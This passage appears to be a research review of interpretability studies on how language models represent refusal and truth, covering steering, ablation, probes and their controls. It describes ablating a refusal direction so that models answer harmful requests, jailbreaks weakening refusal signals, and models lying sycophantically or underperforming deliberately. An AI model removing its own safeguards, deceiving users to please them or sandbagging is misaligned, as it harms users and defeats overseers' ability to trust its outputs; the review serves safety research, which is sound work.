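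Physicists and neuroscientists call the same formula the participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies it to the variance of a transformer's activations, where N is the number of equally active dimensions that would give the same result. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of a ten-dimensional signal with 95% of its variance in two dimensions. If those two have equal shares and the other eight divide the rest equally, N is about 2.2.

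N can be small even when many weak contributors together supply much of the variance. If one contributor supplies half of the variance and 500 others supply 0.1% each, N is only 4.0, but removing the largest four would leave almost half of the variance. It is therefore safer to report N together with the number of contributors needed to reach 50%, 80% and 95% of the total, as Yap does for latents.

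Contributions with opposite signs need separate treatment. If one component adds 5 to a projection and another subtracts 4, the formula gives 1² / (25 + 16), or about 0.02 contributors, which makes no sense. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image and audio generators, applies the formula to absolute sizes, which here gives 9² / 41, or about 2.0. That is a sensible count of active components, but it doesn't reflect how much they cancel out. Correlated contributors cause a similar problem because their variances don't add up to the total variance.

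N also depends on which units are counted, so a reported value needs to name them. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed N for the vectors of 1,036 concepts, using each vector's squared entries as the contributions. The median was in the hundreds in the middle layers of each model family, even though each vector is a single direction. If we rotated the axes so that one axis lay along a vector, that vector's N would fall to 1 without any change in the model.

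### Large effects and small shares

In the shop model, steering along the direction v had a strong effect, but v supplied only 3% of the natural variance. The effective number of contributors to that variance is 50.8 out of 51. Fisher's formula for the variance that a genetic variant contributes is 2p(1 − p)a², where p is the variant's frequency and a is its effect, so a variant with a large effect can contribute a small share of the variance if it is rare.

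A rare genetic variant with a frequency of 0.0001 that raises a trait by 2 standard deviations per copy would explain 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 2², or about 0.08%, of the trait's variance. A thousand variants with a frequency of 0.5 and an effect of 0.03 standard deviations per copy would each explain 0.045%, and together they would explain 45%. The rare variant has 67 times the effect of each common one, but it explains little of the variance because only about one person in 5,000 carries it.

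The same reasoning applies to a direction. If behaviour changes by b for each unit of projection, and the projection has a standard deviation of σ across ordinary prompts, the direction contributes b²σ² to the variance in behaviour, if the projection varies independently of everything else. Steering experiments estimate b but not σ, because the experimenter chooses how far to move the projection. In the shop model, σ was 0.2, so steering with α = 4 moved the projection by 20 standard deviations.

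Real experiments can also go well beyond the normal range. Yap's strongest steering for tool use added a vector 12.8 times as large as the paper's measure of the residual stream's normal size. The response was not proportional to the steering strength, α. At α = 2, the share of scenarios in which the agent used no tools rose from 38% to 58%. At α = 3, it fell to 26%, and the agent made about three times as many tool calls as without steering, 88% of them web searches. Scaling down the effect at α = 3 would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of what small changes do.

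Researchers could estimate the share better by recording the projection on ordinary prompts, steering in small steps within that range, and combining the measured b and σ. A direction with a small share can still be important, because the size of the effect matters more than the share for rare and serious failures. For example, a direction that was active on only one prompt in 5,000, but made the model sabotage its task each time, would explain almost none of the variance in behaviour across prompts.

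### Hidden and spurious contributors

Testing components one at a time can miss redundant contributors. Suppose a model refuses a request if either of two components detects harm. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal, so individual tests find no contributors, even though ablating both stops the model from refusing. If the model instead refuses only when both components detect harm, ablating either one stops it from refusing, and the two effects add up to 200% of the total. Joint tests can distinguish these cases, but 50 components form 1,225 pairs and more than a quadrillion subsets.

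There are reasons to expect redundancy in some networks. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) trained image networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With more dropout, the variance of the activations was concentrated in fewer directions. They interpret this as a more redundant code that survives the loss of some neurons. Their measure applies to a whole layer, so researchers can use it as a warning that ablating one component at a time may mislead, but not to identify which components back up a particular trait.

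Steering can lead to the opposite mistake of finding too many contributors. If a model's output depends on only the first two of three entries in an activation vector, adding (1, 0, 0) has the same effect as adding (1, 0, 5). *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86–94% of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on output. Several different vectors that each control refusal, for example, could therefore be the same effective direction with different inert parts added, so the similarity of two vectors is a poor guide to whether they work through the same mechanism.

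A direction can pass tests of reading, steering and ablation without carrying the trait in normal use. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues on interventions that act through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose an activation is (r, d), where r tracks honesty but no later layer uses it, and d is always 0 in ordinary use but would change behaviour if it moved. The projection onto (1, 1) tracks honesty because d is 0. Steering along (1, 1) changes behaviour because it moves d. Ablating (1, 1) also changes behaviour, because it turns (r, 0) into (r/2, −r/2). Examining r and d separately would expose the illusion by showing that d, the only part that affects behaviour, never varies in ordinary use.

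### Controls

Adding or removing any large vector can disturb a model, so researchers need to compare steering results with those from random vectors of equal size, and the effects of removing a subspace with those of removing a random subspace of equal rank. Nadaf (2026) used both controls in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a study of how training on narrowly harmful data can make a model behave harmfully in general. Removing a chosen subspace throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random one of equal rank left them at 27.5%. Adding the chosen subspace to an untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of equal size produced none.

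Removing a random subspace of equal rank may be harmless simply because activations usually vary little within it, and Nadaf notes that the study did not match this property. Jiang did, by choosing random directions along which activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. Ablating them removed at most 0.4% of above-chance accuracy. Comparing variation can also reveal when a null result is uninformative. In one of Jiang's models, ablating the probe's direction had almost no effect, but activations varied no more along that direction than along a random one, so the result does not show whether the model used the information.

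A method can pass the random control and still damage more than the trait it targets. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B. Prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with their method and to 3.24 with an older one, while random erasure left it at 0.69. The older method would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part-of-speech information.

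Tests also need held-out contexts, meaning kinds of prompts not used to find the direction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that after erasure with the method of Belrose and colleagues, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure, so that score is no evidence about new data. Even on new data, an average over all cases can hide what happens within groups. He and colleagues erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube from the embeddings (numerical summaries) of hospital X-rays. Across all patients, a classifier trained on the erased embeddings did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone, but it could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a probe for dishonesty could fail across all topics combined and still work within each one.

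Finally, researchers must check general competence, because a damaged model may stop lying or refusing only because it can no longer answer properly. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method they tested. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent, so that gibberish could not inflate the results. The model trained without the chosen subspace passed that check and gave more coherent answers than before, but it completely failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. The intervention may therefore have removed the ability to act as a bad adviser at all, a broader change than removing one disposition.

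## Refusal: one effect, several directions

The strongest evidence for the single-direction account comes from refusal. Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests, usually in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which makes refusals easy to count. In many models, changing one direction greatly changes the number of refusals.

### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones, at every layer and at several token positions just before the reply. From these candidate vectors, they kept the one that changed refusal most effectively on separate prompts while disturbing the model's other behavior least.

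Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction almost eliminated these refusals, and scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic barely changed. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests as well. One model refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

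They were more cautious about what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, as the yoga reply suggests, with refusal as a consequence. They also called their work an existence proof, which is fair because they chose each vector from many candidates for its effect. The experiments show that each model has at least one such direction, but not that it has only one.

The claim that this direction is necessary for refusal also needs qualifying. Llama-2 models come with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidelines. After the direction was ablated, the largest Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without the system prompt, but to only 4.4% with it. Evidently, something other than the ablated direction could still produce refusals.

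Some later results favour the single-direction account. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a refusal direction from one safety-trained language also works in others. Other results depend on the model family. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compared the refusal direction with the main direction in which alignment training shifts activations on harmful prompts, beyond its effect on harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) was 0.86 in a Gemma model and 0.77 in a Llama model, but only 0.50 in a Qwen model.

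### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation instead of averaging to search for vectors that control refusal but leave the answers to harmless requests unchanged. Ablating these vectors lowered the scores of seven models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by about 40% less on average than ablating the difference in means. The difference in means therefore probably captured something unrelated to refusal as well.

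They then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, which consists of all the nonzero vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's have length one and are at right angles to one another, and no λ is negative. For b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane in which neither entry is negative. It contains (3, 1) but not (3, −1), although both lie in the same two-dimensional subspace. The restriction is needed because subtracting a refusal direction works against refusal, so a combination with a negative weight could partly cancel itself out.

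Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, testing each by sampling 256 vectors from it. The claim that every direction in a cone works is an idealisation, because more of the sampled vectors had weak effects as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models. Finding a cone also doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms. If refusal depended only on the sum of two entries, which is a single mechanism, adding any vector from the quarter-plane above would still increase it.

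Wollschläger and colleagues looked for separate refusal mechanisms by testing whether ablating one direction affects another. Ablating one of two orthogonal directions leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still link them. Ablating the difference-in-means direction weakened a second, orthogonal refusal direction in later layers, and the reverse was also true. The researchers therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer.

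The search under this criterion found several directions that still affected refusal much more than random vectors did, although the directions found later had weaker effects. In a small Gemma model, ablating more of these directions together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions aren't just copies of one vector.

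It is weaker evidence that the directions belong to separate mechanisms in normal use. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, generated by steering with the difference in means. Two directions can also meet the criterion and still feed into a third one that controls the reply. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for input text that would suppress the first independent direction, to check that it was not a dormant pathway of the kind Jiang warns about, and found some. So text can change the projection onto this direction, but the search was designed to find such text, and ordinary requests may not have the same effect.

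### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in three chat models, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Four cover requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a human. The last covers harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each category, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

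In Gemma, typical cosine similarities between the 11 directions were 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were the closest (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and mistaken refusals were almost at right angles (−0.06). Sampling error can't explain this spread, since directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95.

A similarity of 0.5 between two directions is, on its own, weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles, but activations just before the reply may vary in only a few dimensions, which would make chance similarities larger. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured the effective number of dimensions there in four models, none of them a Gemma model, and found between 8.6 and 14.7. In three of these models,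 about one in twenty pairs of unrelated directions would have a similarity above a threshold of 0.41 to 0.51, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues also drew the harmless prompts for ten of their 11 categories from the same pool, which gives those directions something in common whatever the model does.

The steering results are stronger evidence. Joad and colleagues added each direction while Gemma responded to 100 requests it should decline and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each group. At high strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both groups. Any effective directions would look alike there, so lower strengths are more informative. At strength 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma refuse 100% of the requests it should decline and 66% of the harmless ones. The crime direction gave almost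 the same result at strength 30, with 98% and 66%. The similarity between the two directions is only 0.41, yet both produce nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

There was one clear exception. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both rates at about 50%, where they had started.

The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave for refusing. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat it as human, it cited its own limitations in every refusal, even when the request was harmful. With the crime direction, it cited harm or ethics in 88% of refusals. The link between direction and reason was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which most often gave ethical reasons with the first direction too.

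### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for the source of this pattern. At each of three layers in Gemma, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. They kept the top 1,000 for each of the 11 categories and compared the lists.

Most pairs of lists shared more than 800 latents. Joad and colleagues describe the latents that appear on all 11 lists as a reusable core and count 878 to 893 of them, depending on the layer. These counts must be too high, because some pairs in their own comparisons share only 731 to 787 latents, and the core can't be larger than the smallest overlap. Adding the average direction of just ten latents per category reproduced the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, while random latents had weaker and less regular effects.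 Hundreds of latents can therefore be associated with refusal even though a few are enough to produce it.

The remaining latents form a long tail, and each appears on only one or a few lists. Some respond to requests to transcribe audio or draw a landscape, and others to requests for harassing messages. Joad and colleagues interpret the core as controlling whether the model refuses and the tail as shaping how it does so. This fits the steering results, but the evidence for the tail's role is mainly overlaps and labels that a language model wrote after seeing the prompts that activated each latent most. Those labels depend on the data, and one latent was labeled as relating to harmful communications in one dataset and to unsupported media in another. A stronger test would change only the tail latents and check whether the wording changes while the refusal rate stays the same.

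### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

The yoga example left open whether the 2024 direction represents harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. The paper compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply.

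Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model went on to accept were close to other harmful requests. Just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, so the same requests were close to harmless ones that the model accepted. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, although the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in a Llama 2 model.

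Zhao and colleagues then showed the model a request, asked whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No", so that recognising harm meant agreeing. For a request to make a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", so this direction can't simply be a push towards refusing. Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer at "No", which they take as a sign that the model's judgement of the request has not changed.

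That second inference is less secure, because a push towards refusal would also produce words like "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". The direction clearly affects which words the model produces, but after that change the answer is no longer a good guide to the model's judgement.

The distinction also matters for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Zhao and colleagues found that with some jailbreaks the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. A detector based on the harmfulness signal in a Qwen2 model recognised 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a separate safety classifier. *HARC* (2026) builds on this separation with a training method that couples the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

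Harm is also distinct from moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 and measured how much of the difference in refusal moved with them. Exchanging a whole subspace of moral content affected refusal about as much as exchanging a single harm direction, but the effect on moral judgement kept growing as more directions were exchanged. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In Llama, refusal depended more broadly on moral content, so the inputs to refusal may vary between model families even where one direction controls the output.

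### Can a direction from mixed examples restore the single-direction account?

Ablation distinguishes the categories better than steering does. After Joad and colleagues ablated a direction derived from safety prompts, Gemma refused none of the test requests about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, but it still refused 34–45% of the requests in the four categories unrelated to safety. For Llama and Qwen, the figures were mostly 28–49%, though lower for incomplete requests. The Llama and Qwen figures are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues had selected the test requests based on what Gemma refused.

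*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using subspaces of one to five dimensions. It defined a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that gives reliable control, beyond which adding more brings little improvement. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in two models, and three ways of constructing the subspace produced different directions that worked about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough when the model refused harmless requests because an instruction told it to refuse everything. Five or fewer might still be enough, because the method may have missed the right ones. But the result suggests that a model can produce the same words of refusal by following an instruction, with little involvement of the safety direction.

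Defenders of the single-direction account can reply that a direction computed from one kind of prompt is a poor estimate of a general refusal direction, and that mixing examples from different categories would average out what is specific to each. Results from Joad and colleagues give this some support. Ablating a direction built from all 11 categories removed 70–87% of refusals across the three models, while most single-category directions removed far fewer.

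Their detailed results are less favourable. The reported figures match the best results across all the ways of choosing the examples, and the evenly mixed directions did much worse on average.

| Model | Refusals removed, reported figure | Evenly mixed directions, average of five | Best direction, safety and content-policy requests | Best direction, other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 87.1% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
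| Llama | 69.5% | 37.9% | 78.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemma | 81.1% | 45.8% | 96.9% | 40.6% |

The Qwen figure is for a direction from a single dataset of safety prompts, so mixing categories can't explain its breadth. The Llama and Gemma figures are each for the best of five attempts, as measured on the test requests themselves, so they are optimistic. The choice of examples also mattered a great deal. In Qwen, evenly mixed directions from different samples removed between 17% and 64% of refusals.

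A mixed direction should have some success for geometric reasons alone. If 11 vectors of equal length all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to one another, their average has a similarity of about 0.74 to each of them. An average would thus overlap substantially with every category even if each had its own mechanism. Still, the best directions removed between 41% and 76% of refusals unrelated to safety, which is too many to dismiss. The reply shows that one well-chosen vector can suppress many kinds of refusal, but not that all refusals depend on that vector, since a large share of them survived its removal in Gemma and Llama.

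### In what sense refusal is one thing

The tendency to refuse harmful requests behaves like a single quantity that many different vectors can raise or lower. This is enough to support the weak single-direction account, even though the direction isn't unique and may not represent harm. The strong account fails for refusal in general, because removing the safety direction often doesn't stop models from refusing for other reasons.

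It is still an open question whether the strong account holds for safety refusals alone. Steering and ablation show that the direction strongly affects refusal, but they don't show how much of the ordinary variation in refusal it explains.

The single-direction account may also fit refusal unusually well because of how models acquire it. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest precursor before safety training. The model's representation of moral content had formed much earlier, and later training rotated it without rebuilding it. It seems that the model could already recognise harm and that safety training added a narrow control over its replies. A disposition that draws on many kinds of knowledge acquired earlier, as honesty probably does, may have no comparable single control.

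## Honesty: truth directions from general to narrow

Honesty is harder to measure than refusal. A refusal is visible in the reply, but judging honesty also requires knowing what the model computes to be true. Many experiments on honesty therefore study something easier to label, usually whether a statement is true.

### Truth, belief and honesty

A model that writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may or may not be lying. If it learned this error from its training data, it may represent the statement as true, and the mistake is honest. If it represents Canberra as the capital but writes Sydney because the user seems to prefer that answer, it is lying. If the user asked for a wrong answer for a quiz, the model represents the statement as false but deceives nobody. A probe that reads what the model represents as true should rate the statement as true in the first case and false in the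 other two, so it could not distinguish the lie from the quiz answer.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) separate these questions by studying only whether statements are true. They exclude deception and compliance, such as when a user tells a model to answer incorrectly and it answers that Paris is in Egypt.

Role-play makes it unclear what a model believes, because the same model can argue as a climate scientist or as a conspiracy theorist. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief, which is the answer the model consistently gives as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. The definition applies even when the model has been told to play a flat-earther. The paper justifies this on safety grounds, because users see the same falsehood whatever produced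 it. But an actor who speaks a villain's lines is not lying in the ordinary sense, so a detector built on this definition measures something broader than dishonesty.

### The dispute over a general truth direction

Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on one kind of simple statement, then tested them on others. In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained on comparisons between numbers classified translations of Spanish words with more than 95% accuracy. They also asked a model to label statements as true or false, and shifted its activations along a direction by the average gap between true and false statements. They scored the effect on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 meant no change and 1 meant the model labeled false statements as true with as much confidence as it labeled true ones.

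In the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference-in-means direction computed from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for making the model treat false statements as true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the statements about equally well.

True statements are often more probable as text, so a truth probe might detect probability instead. Negation separates the two, because the most likely continuation of "Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such statements, so the truth probes were detecting more than probability. The distinction was less clear in steering. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why the difference in means between likely and unlikely text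 scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, better than some truth directions.

Levinstein and Herrmann had meanwhile shown that earlier probes, trained by Azaria and Mitchell, failed on statements containing the word "not". They concluded that there was still no lie detector for language models. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure by a truth subspace with two dimensions. Let y be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then roughly

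yg + yps

where g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns g + s. If g and s are at right angles, it gives a negated statement the score

y(|g|² − |s|²).

The probe therefore works on negated statements if g is longer than s, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and labels true statements as false if s is longer. A classifier using both directions reached 95% accuracy on lies a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, one of its authors accepted that g might itself be a combination of other features.

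The relative lengths of g and s depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured them in a 32-layer Llama model. At layer 7, s accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers g dominated. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in the middle layers. Part of the dispute over negation was therefore about which layers to examine.

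Layer choice does not explain every failure. Poulis and colleagues also tested statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on them, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles, so the phrasing of a prompt can determine which truth direction a researcher finds.

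Several directions may also change a model's verdict on a simple fact. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) took the method Wollschläger and colleagues had used for refusal and applied it to truth. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, every direction sampled from a five-dimensional cone reliably flipped the model's yes-or-no answers. In the smallest Gemma model, the success rate fell from 100% with two dimensions to 27% with five. But the search rewarded vectors that produced "Yes" when added and "No" when ablated. A direction for agreeing with the user would also pass that test, so the cones are weak evidence about how many truth directions there are.

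### Five types of truth and two types of lying

Ying and colleagues proposed that the two sides of the dispute had each found part of the picture. According to their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model has some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in a single domain, and others in between. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides
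- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, meaning whether a description of an action as wrong or not wrong is correct

They added two types of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. In the matching honest case, the same user favoured the model's original answer. The model switched on only 8.5% of questions, and more often when it had been less confident. Some switches may therefore be changes of mind in response to an apparent expert rather than lies. Restricting the data to confident or correct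 original answers gave similar results, so these changes of mind probably don't explain the main finding.

For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user would then expect falsehoods, the researchers counted a true statement as a lie.

Probes trained on any of the five types of truth transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes transferred more selectively to three existing tests, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played lies. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, close to chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance.

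The two failures have different implications. Sycophantic lying produces answers that are false, or at least disowned, so a general detector of what the model represents as true ought to catch it. Expectation-inverted lying reverses the labels, so a perfect detector of literal truth would rate every "lie" as true and score 0. The score of 0.28 therefore partly reflects how Ying and colleagues define a lie, and it doesn't show that the model has a separate representation of truth for dishonest characters.

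A probe trained on all the domains together performed well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists even though probes trained on single domains fail to find it.

### How to tell whether two probes agree

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine similarity of their directions, but it predicted transfer poorly. Definitional and empirical probes transferred almost perfectly even though their directions were nearly at right angles. Ying and colleagues replaced it with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

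cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The formula gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot and almost none to directions along which they hardly vary.

For example, suppose the probes w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10) are applied to activations whose two entries are independent, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The second entry hardly affects either probe's score, so the two probes agree in practice. Their Mahalanobis similarity is (1 − 0.01)/(1 + 0.01), or 0.98, while their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, which makes them look like opposites.

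Real activations resemble this example. Activations in the 70-billion-parameter model had 8,192 entries but an effective dimensionality below 200, so most of a probe's weights could change with little effect on its output. Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, it explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained 1% to 55%.

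The fit is close because the Mahalanobis similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained in the test domain and separates the cases there almost perfectly, a probe A whose scores correlate strongly with B's must also separate them well. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, since calculating it requires a probe already trained on labeled examples from the new domain. Given the close fit, low ordinary cosines between truth directions are poor evidence of separate mechanisms on their own, though researchers have often cited them as such.

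### A shared direction or a combination of separate ones

A probe can fail to transfer even if a general direction exists. Suppose the first entry of an activation is y in both domain A and domain B, where y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second entry is 3y in domain A, but in domain B it is independent of y and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3. A probe built from the difference in means in domain A points along (1, 3), so it relies mostly on the second entry. It scores about 0.56 in domain B, as badly as the truth probes did on sycophancy. Yet the direction (1, 0) separates true from false perfectly in both domains.

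Success with joint training is not conclusive either. Suppose activations are (y, 0) in domain A and (0, y) in domain B. The model has no shared representation of truth, but a probe along (1, 1) classifies both domains perfectly because it adds two unrelated signals. The jointly trained probe in the study by Ying and colleagues might do the same, since its training data included every domain on which they tested it.

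Training probes on several domains and testing them on another would help separate these explanations. A probe should still work in the omitted domain if it has found a shared direction, but fail if it has found a sum of separate signals. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25 percentage points of accuracy on new data, but probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. This is evidence that the direction is at least broadly shared.

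Ying and colleagues used a staged version of iterative nullspace projection to find both general and narrow truth directions. They first applied it to all domains together, and the first five directions all worked across domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on single domains using what was left. Most of these probes still worked well in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

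This is good evidence that some information about truth is domain-specific. The number of directions is less informative, because nullspace projection is a poor way to count them. The study's main text and appendix also give different numbers for the intermediate steps.

To study truth directions between the general and the narrow, Ying and colleagues erased information about one type of truth and retrained probes on the others. The new probes were still perfect in their own domains, but each transferred to only some of the rest. To explain this, they fitted a model in which any group of domains can share its own subspace. In the fitted model, subspaces shared by three to six domains had the most capacity, while the fully general subspace and those specific to single domains had comparatively little. This analysis assumes that erasing a domain removes every direction the domain uses, but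 erasure can stop linear probes by removing a single dimension, and others may remain. The capacities are therefore rough estimates, though the uneven transfer does not depend on them.

Something similar may hold for types of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on the difference between an honest and a deceptive instruction, each followed by the same factual statements. They varied the instructions to match types of deception such as bluffing, evasion and forgery. The best single probe raised the average AUROC on ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The 0.797 is optimistic because they chose the probes by their results on those same datasets. In a separate test on data written for 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases but was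 among the three best in only 8. The scores of six probes, including those for evasion and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The 16 labels therefore seem to correspond to fewer directions, each covering several types.

### Base models and chat models

Training a model to act as an assistant seems to make its representation of sycophantic lying less aligned with those of other kinds of falsehood. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models made from them. Probes trained on definitional, logical, empirical and fictional truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70-billion-parameter Llama base model and 0.62 in its chat model. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar loss of alignment, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights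 more strongly.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. If a model no longer represents false agreement with the user as it does other falsehoods, whatever discourages falsehoods may have less effect on it. But the experiment shows only that the representation and the behaviour both change with training. Assistant training could make models more sycophantic for some other reason and alter the representation as a by-product.

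### Probes that learn the prompt

High transfer scores can be misleading when every lie in the data comes from the same kind of prompt. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on honest and false answers to questions about geography, science or history in a small Qwen model. All six transfers from one subject to another had a perfect AUROC of 1.0. But every lie followed a request to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognize the prompt template rather than dishonesty. The results across layers are consistent with this. Transfer from geography to science was at least 0.965 at every layer, whereas the general truth direction that Poulis and colleagues studied became dominant only partway through the layers.

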